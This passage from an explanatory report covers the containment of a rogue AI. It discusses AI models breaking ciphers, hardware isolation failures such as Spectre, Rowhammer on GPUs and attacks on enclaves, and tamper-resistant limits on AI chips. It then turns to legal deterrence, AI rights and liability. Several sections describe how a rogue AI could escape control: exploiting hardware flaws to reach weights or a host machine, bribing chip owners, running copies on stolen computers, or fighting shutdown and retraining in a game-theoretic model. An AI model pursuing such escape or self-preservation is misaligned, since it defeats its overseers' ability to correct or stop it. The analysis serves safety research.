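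An AI would probably have more success with obscure designs. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) presents CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mainly from past NIST competitions. Five AI models each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that had no known practical break. With two queries, models recovered the whole 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme that is not in use. They also found a mistake in the published security proof of KINDI, another unused scheme.

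Mythos also attacked LEA, a standardized cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos needed fewer than 2³⁰ messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer, though the company was still studying the result. The full cipher is safe for now. Many industrial products contain private ciphers that have had far less scrutiny than LEA. An attacker could afford to examine them at about $100,000 per result.

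### Faulty code has done more damage

Judging by the best-known cases, programming errors have so far done more harm than broken mathematics, although nobody seems to have added up the losses. Between 2006 and 2008, a mistaken edit to the OpenSSL library in Debian, a version of Linux, removed nearly all the randomness from its keys. A computer could generate only 32,768 different keys of a given type, so an attacker could try them all. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL that let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. Heartbleed affected about half a million websites and, like the Debian error, could be exploited without breaking a cipher.

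Weak mathematics has caused serious harm too. The spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, used a flaw in the hash function MD5 to forge a Microsoft signature. Thieves who took tens of millions of card numbers from the retailer TJX reportedly got in through WEP, a badly designed system for encrypting Wi-Fi. But researchers had published serious weaknesses in both years before these attacks, and much of the damage happened because organizations were still using them.

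A sudden mathematical break could be worse than any of these, because even correct implementations would be vulnerable and no patch to the code would fix them. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a late-stage candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on a laptop. An AI that needed to act quickly would still probably look for faulty code first. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found exploitable programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it produced any of its mathematical attacks. The verified libraries described earlier remove many such errors, but an attacker can also steal keys through side channels.

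### Schemes that need no hardness assumption

A few schemes would survive any advance in mathematics. The oldest is the one-time pad. The sender numbers the letters from 0 to 25, then adds a random number to each letter of the message, starting again from 0 after 25. If the random numbers, called the pad, are 5, 23, 1, 10, the message STOP becomes XQPZ. But the pad 9, 1, 11, 12 also turns OPEN into XQPZ, and every other four-letter message has a pad that does the same. All pads are equally likely, so an AI with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from XQPZ except the message's length.

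The pad must be as long as all the messages put together, and nobody may reuse any part of it. Sending a one-terabyte model takes a one-terabyte pad. The numbers must also come from a physical source of randomness, because if a formula generates the pad from a short key, security again depends on the assumption that a mathematical problem is hard. A pad also does not protect against tampering. An AI that knows the message is STOP can work out how to alter the ciphertext XQPZ so that it decrypts to OPEN, without being given the pad.

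A one-time authentication code prevents this. The operator and the machine share two secret random numbers, a and b, for each command. The operator turns the command into a number m and sends it with the tag

t = a × m + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. An AI that sees one command and its tag still faces p equally likely pairs of a and b, and each gives a different tag for any other chosen command. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in p. If p is 2¹²⁷ − 1, that is less than one in 10³⁸.

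This takes little storage for short commands. Each one uses up 32 bytes of secret numbers, so a one-terabyte drive could hold enough to authenticate a command every second for almost 1,000 years. But both sides hold the same secrets, so anyone who breaks into the machine can forge messages from the operator. With an ordinary signature, the machine holds nothing that would help a forger.

Secret sharing splits a key among several people. Suppose the key is the number 5 and any two of three officials should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x, keeping only remainders after dividing by 11. The officials receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3. One official alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key some line passes through that official's point. Two officials can combine their points to find the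 line, and its value at x = 0 is the key. Real systems use a much larger prime than 11.

Each share is as long as the secret, which is not a problem for a key because keys are short. A bigger drawback is that someone must combine the shares, and the computer that does this briefly holds the whole key. Requiring more officials makes it harder for an AI to persuade enough of them, but it also makes it more likely that the key will be permanently lost if some shares disappear.

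Pads, authentication keys and shares also have to reach their holders without relying on ordinary encryption, usually on a drive that a person carries. This is practical between a control room and a few dozen substations, but not for a website with millions of visitors who have never met its owner. That is why most of the internet is protected by public-key cryptography, even though its foundations are less certain.

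## Whether hardware keeps programs apart

The guarantees of verified programs and ciphers assume that the processor and its memory behave as documented. For containing an AI, the most important part of that assumption is that hardware prevents one program from reading or changing another's data. Since 2014, researchers have repeatedly broken this separation on widely sold chips, often using only an ordinary program.

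### What software takes for granted

An operating system gives each program its own map of memory, called a page table. When the program uses an address, the processor looks it up in the map to find where the data is physically stored. A program cannot reach memory that is missing from its map, and only the core of the operating system can change the map. This lets programs share one computer without having to be trusted with each other's data.

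Keeping programs apart rests on two assumptions about hardware. The first is that the processor faithfully carries out a program's instructions, including its safety checks. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) lists methods that depend on this, including sandboxes and the proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro would use to control dangerous machines. The second is that accessing one memory address has no side effects on data at other addresses, which *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) describes as a key property of a secure system.

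A proof about a program, including the one for seL4, starts from these assumptions and cannot establish them.

### Spectre

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred of a processor's clock cycles. To avoid waiting, modern processors predict what the program will do next and start doing it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but this does not undo changes to the cache, a small, fast store of recently fetched data.

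The family of attacks called Spectre exploits what remains there. Suppose a program holds a list of 100 items and checks every request against the length of the list:

1. An attacker asks for item 500, which doesn't exist. That position in memory happens to hold part of a password.
2. The processor has to wait for the length of the list. It predicts that the request is valid, as earlier ones were, and reads the password ahead of time.
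3. Still running ahead, it uses what it read to choose another piece of data to fetch, and that data enters the cache.
4. The length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the results. The program never returns the password.
5. The attacker times how long various pieces of data take to read. The one that arrives quickly is in the cache, and its position reveals the secret.

A proof that this program never returns anything outside its list would be correct, and it would not help.

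The processors vulnerable to Spectre did what their manuals described, so it was not a bug in the usual sense. A manual specifies the result of each instruction but not everything that an outsider can learn from its timing. Designers had assumed that discarded work did not affect security. They could not just correct a faulty circuit, because running ahead causes the leak but also gives the chips much of their speed. Kocher and colleagues found the problem in processors from Intel and AMD and in phone chips based on Arm designs. They concluded that a lasting solution would require manuals to specify what a processor may reveal.

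### Rowhammer

Spectre only lets an attacker read data, but Rowhammer, the attack that Omohundro mentioned, can change it. Researchers described Rowhammer four years before Spectre.

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Repeatedly accessing one row makes the neighboring rows leak faster, and some of their bits may flip before the next refresh. An attacking program only has to access its own data to cause this, and the neighboring rows may belong to another program or to the operating system.

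*RowHammer* (2016) reports that repeatedly accessing one row of memory could flip bits in nearby rows in 110 of 129 modules made between 2008 and 2014, including every module from 2012 and 2013. One attack by Seaborn and Dullien (2015) used this flaw to flip bits in a page table, the map that is supposed to confine a program to its own memory, and another used it to escape from a sandbox.

Rowhammer is closer to an ordinary defect than Spectre is, because memory is supposed to keep its contents. But the circuit's logic is correct. The documented model treats each bit as separate, while the physical cells are now so close together that they disturb one another. In *RowHammer*, a later retrospective, Mutlu and Kim call it perhaps the first circuit-level failure to cause a widespread security vulnerability. The problem tends to get worse as manufacturers fit more cells into the same space.

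### Eight years of Spectre fixes

Chipmakers responded to Spectre partly by clearing or isolating the processor's predictions before sensitive code runs. In August 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented TONTOU, an attack on that approach. According to Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, Intel clears predictions when the operating system's core takes over, and AMD clears them just before each return from a routine. Both methods depend on nothing hostile happening between the clearing and the moment the code runs. TONTOU interrupts the processor in that gap. This is a common-cause failure, because the two companies' designs differed but relied on the same assumption. Kocher and colleagues had warned in 2018 that nobody knew how prediction behaved around interrupts.

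The attack is slow, reading protected memory at about 5.5 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. It found the password file in five of ten attempts, after 18 minutes on average. A complete version exists only for Zen 2, an older AMD design. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports that both companies confirmed the behavior.

A month later, researchers in the Netherlands and Italy announced Branch Target Reuse, which attacks programs that generate machine code while they run. It leaks up to 5.7 kilobytes of data per second on Intel chips, according to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines*. At that rate, an attacker who knew where to look could read a 256-bit key in about six milliseconds, but copying a one-terabyte model would take more than five years. Like the radio and magnetic leaks from air-gapped machines, these attacks threaten keys and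 passwords much more than model weights.

Existing fixes can stop some new variants. After an April paper described an attack on all of AMD's Zen processors, AMD (2026) responded that the attack is another way to exploit known Spectre flaws and that existing guidance still works. There is also little public evidence that criminals use Spectre or Rowhammer, probably because flaws in ordinary software are easier to exploit.

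The fixes make processors slower. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that blocking prediction after every decision a program makes would stop one form of Spectre but severely slow the machine. *PerSpectron* (2026) notes that several defenses either have a high performance overhead or stop only one variant. It suggests switching on the high-overhead defenses only when a detector suspects an attack. The detector is a perceptron, a simple kind of trained model, so hardware isolation would depend partly on a learned defense. If the detector missed an attack, the high-overhead defenses would stay off.

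### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Memory makers also added protection to newer chips, which detect rows with unusually heavy use and refresh their neighbors early. The chips can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers access decoy rows to hide the ones they are exploiting. Researchers have since flipped bits in the three most recent generations of main memory, sometimes with error correction turned on.

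AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Three papers led by Chris Lin at the University of Toronto extended Rowhammer to this memory. The table compares their results on one NVIDIA workstation card, the RTX A6000.

| Attack | First public | Bits flipped per gigabyte | Most serious result | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Lower accuracy in AI models | Yes |
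| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Control of the host computer | Yes |
| GPUThor | September 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host computer | No |

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) flipped bits in a model's weights in a graphics card's memory, which reduced the model's accuracy by up to 80%. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) targeted the card's page tables, which map each program's addresses to locations in memory. A flipped bit can make a program's map point to the wrong place. The attack arranged for that place to hold part of the map itself, so the program could rewrite the map and reach all of the card's memory. The attack used this access to read secret keys and the weights of a language model.

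The host computer also had a hardware unit that limits which parts of its main memory the card can reach. This unit worked correctly, but NVIDIA's driver, the host program that runs the card, trusted data in the memory that the card was allowed to change. The attackers corrupted that data to exploit flaws in the driver and took over the whole machine. A driver that treated everything from the card as untrusted would have stopped this last step, so verified software can still limit the damage from faulty hardware.

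NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defense. The usual kind stores extra check bits alongside each 16 bytes. It repairs one flipped bit and detects two, but three can make it change the data to a wrong value. Error correction uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, and Lin's group found two cloud providers that left it off by default. In *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the attack caused so many flips that two or three sometimes fell within the same 16 bytes. With error correction on, the attack took over the host after about four days of preparation and a final stage of less than two minutes.

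Defenders have a chance to notice during those four days, because the card counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise could alert them. But someone has to be watching the counter, and it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

An AI agent that does machine-learning research often writes and runs its own GPU code, which is the access these attacks need. GPUThor also flipped bits on three similar workstation cards, but it flipped none on the newer cards tested or on those with other types of memory, including the high-bandwidth memory used in most data-center AI chips. This is better evidence that the tested cards resist the attack than that their types of memory do in general, since researchers once thought Rowhammer on GPUs was impractical too.

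### Enclaves and the people who own the machine

A company that rents cloud computers may not trust whoever controls them. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the company's data in memory, inside a protected area called an enclave, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that the protection is active. A developer could use enclaves to keep its model weights secret even if a rogue AI took over the host.

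In 2025 three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, defeated enclaves by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The cheapest device cost about $50 and the most expensive less than about $1,000. The attacks worked because the encryption always scrambled the same data at the same address in the same way. TEE.fail recovered secret keys, including some that Intel systems use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD published advisories, as SecurityWeek reports, but both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products' protection.

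A rogue AI would need a person to attach the device, but not to carry out StackWarp, a software attack on AMD enclaves that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed in January 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), anyone with full control of the host can use an undocumented processor setting to interfere with a program inside the enclave. One faulty signature was enough to reveal a private key. AMD had already released updates for most affected chips. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that the more than 200 vulnerabilities Intel and AMD disclosed in November included critical flaws in Intel's enclave software.

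### Whether AI has found flaws in hardware

No public case from 2026 clearly shows an AI finding a new hardware flaw in a processor already on sale. The closest case involves Apple's M5 chip, which labels small blocks of memory to catch programs using the wrong one. Telepolis' *Wykryto lukę w procesorach Apple M5. Wszystko dzięki Claude'owi* reports that the security company Calif, working with Claude Mythos, found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of an M5 computer despite this check. Although the headline calls this a processor flaw, the article describes an attack on the operating system that the hardware check failed to stop.

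*uGen* (2026) uses AI agents to write demonstrations of attacks on a processor's internal workings, and *ProcReverser* (2026) uses them to infer those workings from the outside. Caspia claimed in 2025 that its AI-assisted checker had found 16 security bugs in the design of OpenRISC, an open processor core, and that a standard tool had found only two of them. Tyson's *Firm says AI-assisted security analyzer found 16 bugs in OpenRISC CPU core* relays this from the company's own email. A checker like this works from a published design, but Intel and AMD keep theirs secret.

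Agents may find more hardware flaws, because the search often requires running enormous numbers of small experiments and noticing odd timings, which they can do without tiring. Defenders would also have less time to recover than they do with software, since a patch can't move memory cells farther apart. When OpenAI's agents found hundreds of flaws in Linux, maintainers had fixed 61 of them by the end of the ten-day project, according to Help Net Security.

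### Designs that separate programs better

Some newer designs address the cause of a problem instead of one attack, as per-row activation counting does for Rowhammer. Suppose bits in a row of memory can flip only after the neighboring rows have been accessed 10,000 times in total. If the chip counts accesses to every row and refreshes the neighbors whenever a count reaches 4,000, the two rows beside any given row can together contribute at most 8,000. No pattern of accesses gets around this, because the chip counts them all. The guarantee holds only if the manufacturer measured the 10,000 correctly and only the nearest rows can cause flips. Lin and his coauthors think such counting could eliminate the vulnerability in principle, though they say nobody has explored its overhead on GPUs.

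CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, attaches limits to each reference a program uses to access memory. The processor checks these limits, and the program cannot forge them. If a program receives access to 100 bytes and tries to read the 101st, the processor stops it. Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, together with other measures, would have reliably blocked at least two-thirds of the memory errors reported to the company in 2019. But a CHERI processor can also execute instructions based on a wrong prediction, and researchers have studied Spectre-style attacks on one. *SCHERI* (2026) proposes a provably secure form of prediction for programs whose timing does not depend on secrets.

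The developers of the seL4 kernel have worked on time protection, which is meant to stop one program from learning about another through timing. The kernel gives programs separate parts of the shared cache and clears the rest of the processor's temporary state whenever it switches between them. The clearing can leak information, because it takes longer after some programs than after others. If clearing takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, the kernel always waits the full 50. With a switch every 10 milliseconds, this wait takes up 0.5% of the processor's time. In tests, the method closed many timing channels but not all, because some processors offered no way to clear everything. It also cannot hide how heavily one program is using the connection to main memory while another runs at the same time.

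The simplest design is to put programs on different computers. Kocher and colleagues consider an attacker who can run code on the victim's own processor to be the main danger. A separate machine removes that access and the shared memory that Rowhammer needs. This is expensive, because cloud companies make money by packing many customers onto each machine. But the expense matters much less for a barrier such as a proof checker or a program that enforces rules than for the AI itself, because the barrier needs little computing power. It can run on its own slow, simple processor that doesn't predict anything, with memory that no other program uses.

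### Putting limits into AI chips

Tegmark and Omohundro propose AI chips that run only with a valid, short-lived token, and Buterin's emergency plan also relies on chips that need regular approval. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues give a more detailed design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It adds a second processor that monitors how the AI chip is used, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering.

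Spectre and Rowhammer are reasons to use that second processor. If the program that checks tokens ran on the AI chip and shared its memory, a flipped bit might change a "no" into a "yes." An attacker has far fewer ways to interfere with a separate processor that runs no outside code. The enclave attacks also suggest storing as few secrets in the chip as possible. Checking a token takes only a public key, which an attacker gains nothing by stealing. But a chip that has to prove its identity or location needs a private key, and the TEE.fail attack extracted similar keys.

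How serious this is depends on who is attacking. An AI acting through software cannot open an enclosure, so the main risk is a flaw in the monitoring processor's code, which the AI might be able to exploit on every chip at once. An owner who wants to remove the limit, or whom an AI has deceived or bribed, can work on a chip in private for months. If each chip has its own key, the owner has to repeat the work for each one. At two days of skilled labor per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take one person 80 years, so the limit could still prevent large clusters even though any single chip could be unlocked.

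Banks have long used tamper-resistant enclosures to protect small devices that hold cryptographic keys. Typically a fine mesh of wires surrounds the circuit, and cutting the mesh makes the device erase its keys. An AI chip is harder to protect this way because it may give off a kilowatt of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure, and because technicians need to service the equipment around it. A false alarm could also disable a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, so owners would push for less sensitive sensors, which would make tampering easier.

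None of these designs protects the chips already in use. An update can change some of a processor's behavior, but it can't add access counters to old memory or a second processor to an old AI chip. Updates often slow the processor, and manufacturers don't always provide them. In May 2026 AMD disclosed a flaw in its Zen 2 processors that could let a program escape from a virtual machine. ServerNews' *AMD предупредила об уязвимости в процессорах на базе Zen 2* reports that AMD had fixed its desktop and laptop chips with firmware but told owners of the EPYC 7002 server chips to rely on the operating system.

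Chips installed before a new rule would make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. If the total doubled every year, their share would be half after one year and an eighth after three. But their combined power would fall only as they wore out, and a rogue AI that needed a few thousand chips could look for them among the old ones.

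## Whether law and deterrence can constrain an AI without assets or personhood

A rule requiring built-in limits on AI chips helps only if the chips' owners follow it, and people often follow unwelcome rules to avoid a penalty. An AI system owns nothing and is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. The law can still act on the companies that build and run AI, or on the banks and suppliers whose services an AI would need. Some legal scholars would also let AI systems own property, so that courts would have something to take away.

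### The judgment-proof problem

Liability deters carelessness because a careless actor expects to pay for the harm it causes. The amount it expects to pay is

q × min(D, A)

where q is the chance that it causes the harm and a court holds it liable, D is the damage and A is its assets. Only the smaller of D and A counts, because a court cannot collect more than the actor owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Lawyers call an actor judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Such actors take too little care, and they also take up dangerous activities too often, as Shavell (2005) adds.

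Suppose a safety measure costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $10 million of expected damage, so it is well worth buying. The table shows what the measure is worth to three actors if courts always identify the actor responsible.

| Actor | Assets | Expected payments avoided | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI without property | $0 | $0 | No |
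| A small company that deploys an AI | $5 million | $50,000 | No |
| A large AI developer | $50 billion | $10 million | Yes |

Even the large developer has too little incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If the damage were $1 trillion, the measure would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, but the developer would gain only $500 million from it. The incentive also shrinks if courts often fail to identify who was responsible. If they trace only one accident in five to the developer, the $10 million in the table falls to $2 million, and the measure is no longer worth buying.

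AI may make it harder to trace harm to its source, which would weaken deterrence because an attacker who does not expect to get caught has little reason to hold back. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an AI to speed up its internet connection. The AI starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI reports that the household has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company acknowledges the one that approved the connection. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, warn that AI could produce cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that are very difficult to trace.

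### Giving an AI something to lose

If an AI can't be deterred because it has nothing to lose, one remedy is to give it something it could lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider an AI that plans strategically, has some power in the world and pursues goals its developer does not want. If its owner discovers those goals, the owner will shut it down or retrain it, and the law will support the owner. Because the AI already faces that outcome, threatening it with a further penalty adds no deterrence.

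In their model, humans and the AI each choose whether to attack the other or hold back. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans. The first two rows of the table use the model's illustrative payoffs. The last row is an invented example of what trade might add. The payoffs for humans mirror those for the AI.

| The AI's choice | Its payoff if humans attack | Its payoff if humans hold back |
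|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hold back, without trade | 0 | 3,000 |
| Hold back, with trade | 0 | 6,000 |

Without trade, the AI and humans are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, so both attack and receive 1,000 each, although each would have received 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein would give such AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI might then sell a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But the gains from many small trades could make peace worth more than victory. With the payoffs in the last row, an AI that expects humans not to attack gets 6,000 from trading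 and 5,000 from attacking.

Peace is still not guaranteed, because if either side expects an attack, its best choice is to attack too. Salib and Goldstein hope legal rights would help signal that humans intend to cooperate. They reject a right not to be shut down, because humans would gain by breaking that promise later and so could not make it credibly. They also reject rights for an AI to copy itself, improve itself and keep its activities private, because these would make it more powerful or its power harder to judge.

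One objection is that an AI with money can buy chips, weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law could withdraw the rights from any AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous. They also argue that an AI able to win a war might still prefer to trade. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40%, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than 40%. But as the AI gets stronger, the terms get worse for humans and the remedy protects them less. An AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% could expect about 98%, so it would reject any deal that left humans more than about 2%. Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, although they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point.

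Giving an AI property to lose deters it only if humans can take the property away. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. The proposal is meant to make AIs less inclined to fight for their survival, and it might, but courts could not then threaten to confiscate those assets.

### Rights and the off-switch

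Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others have warned that rights for AI could make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), US law does not force a choice between granting AI rights and keeping the ability to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein propose personhood like that of a corporation, which the state creates and can dissolve, so the state would stay in control. Only the natural personhood that humans have would create a conflict. Even then, governments may quarantine people or detain them before trial to protect the public. Alexander and Simon compare these restrictions to suspending an AI while preserving its weights and current state, which is reversible. They think permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

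Alexander and Simon address whether the law would permit an off-switch, but even a lawful switch may fail to reach every copy of an AI. Dissolving a company doesn't stop software running on someone else's computer. Legal review also delays a shutdown unless it happens in advance. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI could carry out safety reviews, but the off-switch would then depend partly on a trained model.

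*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status might itself encourage advanced AIs to cooperate. This is plausible if an AI expects to gain from the legal system over many years, but much less plausible if it can gain more by taking control immediately.

### Companies run by algorithms

An AI might obtain many of these powers without any new rights. According to LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor Shawn Bayern showed in 2014 that anyone can confer legal personhood on an algorithm by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The company can then own property and sign contracts as the algorithm decides. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) responds to critics who expect courts to find a way to prevent this.

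*Algorithmic Entities* predicts that companies controlled by algorithms will prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies controlled by humans. One likely advantage is that there is no manager who could go to prison. The company's legal identity would also help conceal that an algorithm was in charge, and the company could move quickly to a country or state with looser rules.

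Some US states have passed laws against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws stop an AI from becoming a legal person, but in Bayern's method the legal person is the company. A broader bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar an AI from managing a company or owning property. Such a ban would block Bayern's method more directly, if officials could tell who was really making a company's decisions.

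Arbel and colleagues would regulate AI-run companies instead of banning them. In their proposal, AIs run an "A-corp" but identifiable humans own it. The AIs need a digital certificate to act for the company, so each of its actions can be traced to the owners. The A-corp could also lose its property if it broke the law, so the AIs running it would have reason to obey and to keep AIs with different goals from taking control.

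But an A-corp with $5,000 in the bank is almost as judgment-proof as an AI without property. Its owners could also withdraw its money before a lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues expect business partners to avoid companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause. They point out, however, that a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to choose which company to deal with.

Arbel and colleagues also consider an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. They reply that courts could see and seize its assets, and that other A-corps would have reason to help defend the system they profit from. The second safeguard is weaker if the other A-corps use similar models, since they might all turn on humans for the same reason. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could require developers to train models in more varied ways, which would help with this problem.

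### Deterring an AI that nobody controls

All these proposals assume an AI that responds to incentives. Deterrence requires an opponent that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment, and Generous, Cook and Pruet think a powerful rogue AI is unlikely to work this way. They say economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

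They state this argument briefly and do not test it. The first part is open to question, because an AI that can carry out a long plan must account for obstacles, including penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that deterrence requires no fear or pain, only a goal that the penalty would hinder. The second part is harder to answer. If a rogue AI runs 1,000 copies with one shared goal, each on its own stolen computer, seizing one computer removes only a thousandth of its capacity. Such an AI also has little use for a bank account or a contract that a court could cancel.

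For this situation, Generous and colleagues recommend detection and response instead of threats. They want researchers to study rogue AI on an air-gapped machine and governments to prepare teams and equipment in case one escapes. They also warn that developers train AI on published methods for catching malicious behavior, and compare this to handing an enemy one's war plans.

States might still deter one another from taking risks with AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which a country that tries to dominate others through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its data centers. Loss of control in one country endangers the rest, so the threat of sabotage could also discourage reckless development. But the threat acts on governments, so it would not constrain an AI that had already escaped.

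*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws without needing threats. This could make ordinary agents safer, but developers would instill the obedience largely through training, so it is a learned defense and would fail if the training failed.

### Making companies pay

Liability can deter developers without any theory of how an AI makes decisions, because developers have money, property and customers to lose. It can also give them a reason to install physical barriers before anything goes wrong. The strength of that incentive depends partly on which rule courts apply. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care.

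Shavell shows that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does. In the earlier example, a $3 million safety measure cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, a company that cannot cover the damage reduces its expected loss by 1% of its assets if it buys the measure, so the measure is worth buying only if the company has at least $300 million. Under negligence, buying the measure frees the company from liability, which saves it 2% of its assets, so $150 million is enough.

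A negligence rule has two disadvantages for AI. Courts must decide what counts as proper care, which is difficult when even developers disagree about how to control their systems. And a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may release a system whose dangers outweigh its benefits. Strict liability avoids both problems, but only if the company can afford to pay the damages.

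Neither rule deals with a catastrophe that would bankrupt any company or leave no court to hear the case. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Salib and Goldstein cite, would have courts impose the missing penalty earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a near miss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its developer has $50 billion:

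1. The expected damage from the catastrophe is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion.
2. The developer could pay only $50 billion, so it expects to pay 0.1% of that, or $50 million. The other $950 million of expected damage does not affect its decisions.
3. A near miss is the only chance to charge for the rest, and it happens 10% of the time. The court therefore adds $950 million ÷ 10%, or $9.5 billion, to the ordinary damages.

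The developer can pay $9.5 billion, so the threat is credible. But the court has to estimate the probability of something that did not happen, and experts could disagree by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages. If the near miss did $10 million of harm, this award would be 950 times as large. Penalties this large would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, including from outsiders who could learn from them.

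*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) examines requiring smaller companies to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy liability insurance. Few would buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. But both requirements can exclude companies with few assets whose work is worth doing.

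Insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can check its precautions and adjust the premium accordingly. Otherwise the company may take less care, because the insurer will pay. Shavell notes that insurers can check equipment more easily than behavior. That would favor many non-learned defenses, since it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a relief valve or a data diode is in place than that staff read alerts promptly. But an insurer's funds, like the company's, are limited, so no policy could cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe in full.

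The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI systems. A victim does not have to show that the developer was careless, and a court may presume a defect if the product's complexity makes one too difficult to prove. However, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged personal property or lost personal data. A company hacked by an AI agent would have to rely on other laws. The directive also doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so a developer without assets remains judgment-proof.

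### What officials did after the 2026 incidents

The July break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but the same abilities could have done far more. US officials focused on the developers. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

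On September 30, 11 weeks after the break-in, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure did not prompt it. On September 29, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

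An inquiry that starts two months later can make developers more careful next time, but it cannot interrupt an attack that lasts three days.

### Checks by banks, cloud providers and laboratories

A rogue AI outside its developer's computers would need somewhere to run and probably some way to pay for it. Companies that sell computing or payment services could refuse customers they cannot identify, as banks already have to. US rules require banks to follow procedures that give them a reasonable belief that they know who each customer is.

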